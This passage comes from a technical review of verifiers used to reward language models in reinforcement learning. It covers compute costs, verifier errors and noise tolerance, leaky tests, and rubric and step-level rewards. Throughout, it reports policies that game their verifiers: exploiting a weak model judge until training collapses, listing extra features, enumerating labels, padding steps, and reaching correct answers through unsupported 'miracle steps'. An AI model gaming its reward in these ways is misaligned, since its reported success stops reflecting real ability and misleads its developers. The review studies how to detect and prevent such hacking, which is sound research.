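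The overhead of written reasoning varies between setups. TinyV-Think roughly tripled the time per step on eight A100 GPUs, while Huang and colleagues' verifier added 25.7% on 32 H100s. Huang and colleagues' rollouts could also be more than twice as long, which reduces the verifier's share of the compute. A run on their hardware took about three days, or 2,300 GPU-hours, so the second stage used roughly 500 to 600 GPU-hours.

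### Building the verifier and paying for labels

TinyV takes little compute to run, but preparing it took a lot. The audit of the rules' rejections needed about a million answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues used 1,024 rollouts per step in reinforcement learning, so generating that many answers would take nearly 1,000 steps, about twice as many as one training run. The labelled collection, including synthetic examples, reached 638,000, four times as many as fine-tuning used.

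Tuning a verifier takes compute once, and the developer can reuse the verifier in later runs. For a single run, a larger untuned model might take less compute overall, even if it uses more for each verdict.

Saving compute on the verifier can also waste more compute in training. R1-Distill-Verifier needed only 8,000 answers from a larger model and 8,000 GPT-4o labels, but policies learned to exploit it in all three of Huang and colleagues' tests. One failed run on their hardware wastes far more compute than checking the verifier would have taken. Testing a verifier on their 13 kinds of meaningless answer takes 6,123 judgements, fewer than the 8,192 rollouts in one of their training steps.

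Monitoring a run takes little compute because it needs far fewer judgements than the run has rollouts. GPT-4o checked the xVerify run seven times, judging one response to each of 1,000 problems every time. This took about 7,000 judgements, while the policy generated about 4.5 million rollouts over 550 steps.

Human labeling takes time rather than compute. To check GPT-4o's labels, two unpaid volunteers each graded 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets. At a minute per answer, that would take each person about 17 hours. The audit schedule described for periodic retraining, with 720 labels over 500 steps, would take 12 hours at the same speed.

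For code, repairing the checker can be cheaper than adding a model. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. That cost covers only tasks already identified as faulty, and the evidence comes from an audit, not a training run.

### Reward models and continuous retraining

In HERO's second stage, a reward model scores every rollout, whether accepted or rejected. Tao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model with policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Scoring a response therefore takes about 1.75 times as many operations as generating it with the smaller policy, and about 0.88 times as many as with the larger one. The added time should be much smaller than these ratios suggest, because the reward model reads responses without generating text. Scoring with the larger reward model they tried would take about ten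 times as many operations, and it changed the results little.

Liu and colleagues designed CompassVerifier both for grading benchmarks and as a real-time reward model. Recognizing invalid responses adds compute during training. An extracted answer doesn't show whether the solution repeated itself, so the verifier has to process the whole response. For a verifier as large as the policy, that takes about as many operations as generating the response did.

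Hong and colleagues list the overhead of training two models as a limitation of Cooper but give no figure. It is simple to estimate for their Qwen experiment because the policy, the verifier and the assistant that rewrites solutions all have 1.5 billion parameters. If one unit is the compute needed to write or read one solution, the policy uses 16 units per problem to write 16 rollouts, and the verifier uses another 16 to read them. The assistant uses 2 units to read one solution and write another. Updating the verifier on that pair takes 6 units, at three units per solution.

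Cooper's verifier adds 24 units of compute, or 150% of generation. The frozen version uses 16 of these, and retraining adds the other 8. When the policy's update is included, retraining adds about 10% to the compute for a step with the frozen verifier. Each failed rewrite adds 2 units, while problems with no accepted rollout need no rewrite. Retraining also needs more memory because the optimizer must store extra values for every parameter. At a common estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, the verifier's memory rises from 3 GB to 24 GB.

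### The designs compared

The estimates below use the policy and rollouts from the worked example. They show the operations each design adds, as a percentage of the operations used for generation. The last column shows measured increases in time.

| Design | Assumed verifier work | Operations added, estimated (%) | Time added, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | A program checks every answer | About 0 | Baseline |
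| Hybrid with direct verdicts | 1.5B model, half the final answers | 2 | 6% per step (Xu and colleagues) |
| Hybrid with written reasoning | The same, plus 500 written tokens | 3.5 | 25.7% over training (Huang and colleagues) |
| Direct-verdict model | 1.5B model reads every full response | 21 | – |
| Reasoning model | 7B model reads every full response and writes 500 tokens | 112.5 | – |
| Panel | Three such reasoning models | 337.5 | – |
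| Periodic oracle | 72B model checks all final answers every tenth step | 21 | – |
| Continuous retraining | 1.5B verifier, with one rewrite by a 7B assistant and one update per 16 rollouts | 42 | – |

The compute the oracle needs depends heavily on how often it runs. In their experiment, Egashira and colleagues had to check every second step to prevent collapse, and checking that often raises the estimate from 21% to 103%. Their own oracle was an exact arithmetic program that used almost no compute.

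If a panel runs on separate GPUs, training is held up only by the slowest member, but the total compute stays the same. Taking five votes from one model takes less compute than using five models if the server processes the response once and reuses the result. Five judgements of 500 tokens then add 162.5% instead of 562.5%.

### Spending the same compute on more training

A developer could instead keep the rules and spend the extra compute on more steps or more rollouts per problem. Huang and colleagues claim that their hybrid would keep its 2.3-point lead, writing that the gap "does not diminish with additional compute". They also point out that SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier policy trained with rules on a tenth as much data, scored only 1.8 points below their rules-only run.

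The claim is based on accuracy curves plotted against training iterations. At any iteration, the hybrid run had used about a quarter more time than the rules-only run. If the rules-only curve had already levelled off, a quarter more iterations would probably not have closed the gap. But the curves come from single runs, with one sampled answer per test problem, and they don't show the effect of using more rollouts at each step. The comparison with SimpleRL-Zoo changes the data and its difficulty, so it doesn't hold compute constant either.

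The random-error model gives a rough test of whether a verifier is worth the compute it uses. Learning speed is proportional to J, so a second stage is worthwhile if it raises J by a larger percentage than it raises training time. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%, which can increase J by at most about 4%. That is far less than a 25.7% increase in training time and slightly less than a 6% increase. On WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules accept only 47% of correct answers, a good second stage could nearly double J.

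More rollouts can also replace some of the lost signal. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and errors are independent. With eight rollouts on DeepScaleR, the rules accept at least one correct answer 54% of the time, compared with 56% for the hybrid. Sampling ten rollouts with the rules alone increases compute by about the same percentage as the hybrid increased time, and it raises the chance to 63%. On WebInstruct-Verified, ten rollouts with the rules reach only 38%, while eight rollouts with a verifier of 90% recall reach 53%.

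That calculation overstates the case for extra rollouts, because the rules' errors cluster on particular problems. This clustering could explain a lasting gap. Gupta and Joshi note that random errors can also leave one when training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. That explanation doesn't apply to Huang and colleagues' runs, because they set the penalty to zero.

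Extra training also can't replace hardening a verifier that the policy can exploit. In the run with R1-Distill-Verifier, more compute would only have made the collapse worse.

Neither hybrid paper reports a rules-only run that uses the second stage's compute for extra rollouts. A fair test would give equal GPU-hours to a hybrid, to rules with more training steps and to rules with more rollouts, and repeat each run with several random seeds. With three seeds each, the nine runs would take about 20,700 H100-hours at the size Huang and colleagues used, or about 1,350 A100-hours at the size of the TinyV run that Xu and colleagues timed.

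## Whether hardened verifiers lead to better reasoning

A hardened verifier can reward correct answers that the old verifier missed and reject wrong answers that the old one accepted. The table lists the main experiments that trained a policy with one of these designs. The design's score comes first in each pair, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Design | Policy | Task | Runs | Compared with | Final accuracy (%) | Oracle reward tracked |
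|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, then untuned model (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1 | Rules alone | 57.3 and 55.0 | Yes, GPT-4o |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1 | Rules alone | 55.6 and 55.0, before collapse | Yes, GPT-4o |
| Rules, then xVerify (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 only | 1 | Rules alone | 21.7 and 15.3 | Yes, GPT-4o |
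| Rules, then TinyV (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | – | Rules alone | 54.5 and 51.8 | – |
| HERO (Tao and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | – | Rules alone | 62.0 and 58.3 | – |
| Judge trained on empty answers (Li, Wu and Liu) | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 10 | Same judge, undefended | 19.0 and 15.4 | Yes, a crude answer check |
| JURY-RL (Chen, Fu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Nine mixed benchmarks | – | Majority vote | 43.9 and 41.4 | Yes, true labels |
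| Cooper (Hong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mathematics | 1 | Frozen verifier | 58.0 and 29.2 | No |
| Cooper (Hong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mathematics | 1 | Rules alone | 58.0 and 57.5 | No |
| Projected audit correction (Moya and colleagues) | Qwen2-0.5B | Digit lookup | 5 | GRPO alone | 97.2 and 2.2 | Yes, exact labels |
| Stricter code tests (Zhang) | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | Python | 5 | Original tests | 0.2 points apart | Yes, the stricter tests |

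### Where the gains come from

Five of the designs beat rules alone by 0.5 to 3.7 points, averaged over several benchmarks. The 6.4-point lead with xVerify was measured only on AIME 2024, where it amounts to about two problems.

Fewer false positives can't explain these leads, because rule-based checkers in mathematics produce almost none. The leads must come from rewarding more correct answers, from ranking the rejected answers, as HERO does, or from chance. Even a much more accurate verifier adds little here. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classifies answers far better than the rule-based Math-Verify but improves the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

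Reducing false positives can produce much larger gains, but these appear where the comparison runs had failed, as happened with Cooper's frozen verifier, on the digit-lookup task and in half of the undefended runs on MATH. Hardening prevented failure in these cases, but that doesn't show that it is better than starting with a verifier that has few exploitable errors. Cooper, for example, scored half a point higher than plain rules.

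The comparison of code tests in the last row is a different experiment, because it removes false positives from a run that is already going well.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per problem. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained one group of policies on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 problems, 400 steps and five random seeds. He fixed the main analysis before training, including a rule that a drop of 1.5 points or more would count as harm.

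The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the stricter tests. On 292 held-out problems graded with the extra tests, the policies trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The leak inflated the training reward but had no measurable effect on average ability.

Both groups improved by only about two points on the held-out problems, though, so a loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the gain from training. The effect may also vary between problems. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems whose original tests were leaky, the stricter tests gave a lead of 1.6 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. But five problems account for 60% of that lead, and it was not clearly reproduced in two other model families.

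These errors stayed harmless for several reasons. Correct programs also passed the leaky tests, so wrong programs that passed received the same advantage as the correct ones in their group. Only about 12% of the groups with an accepted program contained no correct program. The model also had no single trick to learn. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Finally, fewer wrong programs had been rewarded than first appeared. Zhang examined all 2,821 suspect programs that had earned a reward and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

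Developers can find such leaks with little compute. Sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model predicted which problems' tests would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the rewards for wrong code.

### Random errors at high rates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to an otherwise exact reward for MBPP. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems with three tests each and scored it on 90 others by the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they flipped the results of every rollout in a group at once, with a chosen probability, and drew new flips each time a problem came up.

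Averaged over two late evaluations, the score without noise was 89.0%. With noise, the score stayed within one point of that at every tested rate from 5% to 20%, was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than without noise, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim a safe threshold.

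Part of this tolerance comes from the form of the noise, which flips the rewards of a whole group at once and so reverses all its advantages. At 20% noise, four groups in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, so the average signal is 60% as strong. If all eight programs in a group fail every test, a flip gives all eight full reward, and every advantage remains zero. This kind of noise therefore never rewards just one of the eight failures, which is the error that does the most damage on unsolved problems.

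Flipping individual rollouts at a rate of 10% gives a group of eight complete failures a 57% chance of containing at least one false positive. It also lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups did. The score was 88.4% without noise. With 10% noise, it was 88.3% when whole groups flipped, 86.3% when single rollouts flipped and 85.2% when single test results flipped. The two lowest scores each come from only two runs.

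The experiment also can't show whether developers should prefer fewer false positives or fewer false negatives. In a version with unequal error rates, one random draw determined whether all the passing results in a group were flipped, and another did the same for all the failing ones. If only one of the two flips happened, every result in the group became the same and the group provided no training signal. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the training signal unchanged, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

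Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme result in mathematics by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards of 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training with a J of only 0.2 therefore produced nearly 95% of the gain. But the starting score is suspiciously low for this model, which averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' tests. Much of the rise probably came from the model learning to present answers in the expected form, which it can do even with a poor verifier.

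The tolerance also varied by model. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although the random-error model predicts only slower learning at J = 0.4.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. The trained policy also solved fewer problems than the untrained one when given several attempts at each.

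Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and gives other wrong answers 40% of the time. If the label is that particular wrong answer, every correct answer earns 0, while a third of the wrong answers earn 1. J is then −0.33 on this problem, and the error recurs every time the problem comes up. With leaky code tests, a correct program could always earn the reward.

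The experiment somewhat understates the effect of wrong labels, because 16.4% of the labels assumed to be wrong were correct. Its results support checking the labels more than hardening the verifier. Re-checking the labels was the only remedy that worked, and a verifier that compares answers perfectly with a wrong reference will still reward the wrong answer.

### Shared errors and optimistic rewards

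Errors that the verifier accepts on many problems give a better reason to harden the verifier itself. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, training with sampled GRPO raised errors from about 13% of accepted answers to about 79%, compared with 16% under the exact updates described earlier. Errors specific to one problem still became rarer.

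Their two repairs to the verifier removed the same number of errors, but of different kinds. The starting model had learned one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem and, for each problem, another that it accepted only on that problem. One repair made the verifier reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all the problem-specific ones. At the learning rate that a developer would have chosen based on the verifier's reward, true accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At three times that learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The verifier's reward was at least 97.3% in every condition, so a developer would not have seen the loss of accuracy from the reward.

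Sharing parameters between problems may not explain all of this. When each problem had its own parameters, the first repair still led by 6 points, because the starting model gave the two kinds of wrong answer with different probabilities. Sharing would then account for only about 2 of the 8 points at the lower learning rate, which could be chance, but about 32 of the 38 at the higher one. The model had about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has run the same comparison on a language model.

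*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used 4-billion-parameter language models and a different task. A small access-control program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The language model has to name the features that caused the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalizes naming others.

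The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps on the exact score or on a damaged version of it. Where a row has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | True score on held-out programs |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact score with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
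| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Necessary features are all named | 0.692 |
| Decision stated correctly | 0.714 |

Two of these rewards don't penalize naming irrelevant features, and the policy exploited both by naming more of them. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run with the "enough to fix the decision" reward, the reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

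Random misreading at 15% did about as much harm. The apparent contradiction with the studies of noise tolerance arises because a whole reward can have a far higher error rate than each of its criteria. An explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate on each changes the reading of about 80% of explanations.

The language-model judge and the program with a missing rule did no visible harm because they still ranked explanations mostly correctly. Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's chance of preferring the worse of two explanations. On their first set of runs, the loss in true score was roughly proportional to that chance multiplied by the share of steps with a learning signal. The loss per unit of this product was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that overrate explanations as for those that underrate them.

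The size of the damage did not replicate. The loss in accuracy from the "enough to fix the decision" reward was 0.218 in the first setup but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with new software and two models. The loss was positive in all ten runs and clear in seven. These results support the direction of the effect and the advice to test a verifier's rankings in advance, but they do not support a formula for predicting how much accuracy a developer will lose.

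### How far the type of error settles the disagreement

Most of the conflict between these findings can be explained by what the policy could gain from each kind of verifier error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at random, so the policy could not get more reward by learning to trigger them. The leaky code tests made the same errors every time, but each error applied to only one problem, and correct programs were rewarded too. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels withheld reward from correct answers. Naming extra features brought reward on every request and did not require the policy to understand the case.

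Li and colleagues suggest that the sharing of errors across problems could explain why earlier studies disagree. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured sharing in those studies. It also doesn't fit well with the finding that errors confined to one problem became rarer during training in the multiplication task but stayed at the same level in Zhang's main experiment.

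The effect of random errors also depends on the model and the training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs omitted clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. It is fair to say that random errors only slowed learning in many experiments, but it isn't safe to assume the same will hold for a new model.

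Overall accuracy still matters. In another study they cite, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These results don't show what happens between 81% and 92%.

### Few runs, one model family and familiar benchmarks

Differences of two or three points are hard to establish with one run per design. In the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, the final scores of four noise-free runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If mathematics runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and a gain of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true gain of 2 points four times out of five would take about seven or eight runs of each design. An average over several benchmarks may vary less than a score on 90 Python problems, but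 few studies have measured that variation.

The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. The policies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward is meaningless. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A verifier with a J of zero thus gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

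Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in a useful style that resembles code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third is that the gains come from the model's strength, since the bias from clipping looks too small to account for them and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

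Memorized answers can hide the difference between a hardened verifier and a poor one. Both arms of a comparison usually start from the same model, so memorization inflates both scores, and a policy that recalls an answer whatever the reward scores almost as well with the poor verifier. Contamination therefore makes hardening seem less necessary than it is, especially on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. A convincing test would use problems published after the model was released, a second model family, and a control run with random rewards.

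### Correct answers reached by bad reasoning

Even a perfect answer verifier can reward bad reasoning. A policy that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and earns the same reward as one that divides both numbers by 16. GRPO then reinforces both methods equally.

Training on many problems somewhat discourages invalid methods. Striking out digits, for example, fails on 13/39, so it earns less reward on average than a valid method. This effect is weak when the policy has no valid method that works, because a lucky guess then earns more than an honest attempt that fails. There is no such effect when the policy has memorized the answer, because recalling it always succeeds and no derivation can earn more.

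*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six ways in which a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The most serious is the "miracle step", where the correct answer appears although the preceding work doesn't lead to it. Yuan and colleagues probed models for direct answers and linked these steps to recall of the answer. They call the link a correlation because easy problems, guessable answers and rough approximation could also produce such jumps.

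Skipping the reasoning can also become a general strategy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels, and trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. The checker judged the labels without error, but from about step 250 the reward diverged from the true quality of the rules. A second checker, which tested whether an answer still worked on an equivalent version of the problem, kept the reward close to the rules' true quality.

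In the access-control experiment, the right decision was easy to find, so a reward for stating it reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. With this reward, the quality of the reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.714, while the exact reward for reasons raised it to an average of 0.871.

On harder problems, rewarding the answer can also improve the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, and the paper's two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The same measures fell on some other tasks, probably because the policy could get the answer without reasoning well, which is much harder on difficult problems it hasn't memorized.

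### Rubrics and rewards for intermediate results

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a rubric reward, which gives credit for the reasoning as well as the answer. The rubric for each problem lists what a solution should contain, and a model grades solutions against it. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and manual filtering to create the rubrics, so the method is hard to extend to problems that current models can't solve.

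They conclude that reliable reasoning requires checks on the process, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of the rubric from the strength of the model that wrote it and supplied the scoring data. A useful control would have the same strong model grade solutions without a rubric. If the policy improved as much, the rubric would be unnecessary.

A rubric also introduces a new source of error, and hardening the judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi report that on medical questions, policies scored 32.0 when trained with rubrics written without reference answers and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them. In the checklist experiment described earlier, judges who ignored the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even when training used a stronger verifier.

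Some problems allow exact checks of intermediate results, without a judge or a rubric. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) rewards geometry solutions by the share of sub-goals they get right. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this reward scored 7.2 points higher in geometry than training on the final answer alone, 4.6 higher in general mathematics and 2.7 higher in general reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the additional signal, since a solution that fails at the last step still receives some reward. The gain in general mathematics suggests that the policy learned more than how to satisfy geometry sub-goals.

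### Step-level models and their weaknesses

Where exact checks of the steps aren't available, a process reward model can score them, but this brings back the problem of exploitable errors. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that learned to write more steps of a favoured kind (such as "thinking" steps), fewer steps, or meaningless steps that the model scored highly. Adding an exact reward for the final answer helped, but a run with both rewards and double the weight on the step scores still collapsed at training step 365.

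The paper's title refers to a change in how step scores combine. If a solution's value is the sum of its step scores, three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a value of 1.9, and adding an empty step scored 0.9 raises it to 2.8. If the value is the lowest step score, it is 0.1, and adding steps can't raise it.

Partial credit for wrong solutions has a similar weakness. *Cliff* (2026) rewards the part of a solution before its first mistake. If each sound word in a wrong solution earns half as much as a word in a correct one, a wrong solution that stays sound for the maximum length can earn more in total than a correct solution 30% as long. The paper shows that keeping this per-word reward ratio below 0.3 prevents the problem at the observed solution lengths. Its main experiments set the ratio to zero, which also removes any gain from padding.

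Process models can also reward style. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that was trained against one of these models and lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased, whereas a gain from sounder arguments should survive rephrasing.

### VeriGate

*VeriGate* (2026) limits this risk by consulting the process model only when the answer verifier has nothing to teach. If a group contains both accepted and rejected rollouts, training uses the ordinary GRPO advantages. If every rollout receives zero, each step *j* of rollout *i* gets an advantage from the process model:

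advantage = (*c*ᵢⱼ − average *c*) / standard deviation of *c*

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is a score for the step that also accounts for the steps after it. The policy can therefore learn from a wrong rollout with several good steps, even on a problem it can't solve.

Gupta and Joshi report that when a process model supplied the reward for whole solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. They avoided this reward hacking by using the process model only when every rollout failed.

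With the gate, the process model determines the reward on the problems where a false positive has the strongest effect. As in HERO, dividing by the standard deviation also gives small differences as much weight as large ones, so with only two steps to compare, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would produce the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.1. The main protection is that a trick that leads to wrong answers will also appear in mixed groups on other problems, where the answer verifier rejects it. The answer verifier doesn't penalize habits that don't affect correctness, such as confident padding.

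VeriGate also doesn't address miracle steps. They occur in solutions with correct answers, and a group that contains a correct answer reaches the process model only if the verifier wrongly rejects that answer. The policy that struck out the sixes in 16/64 would still receive full reward.
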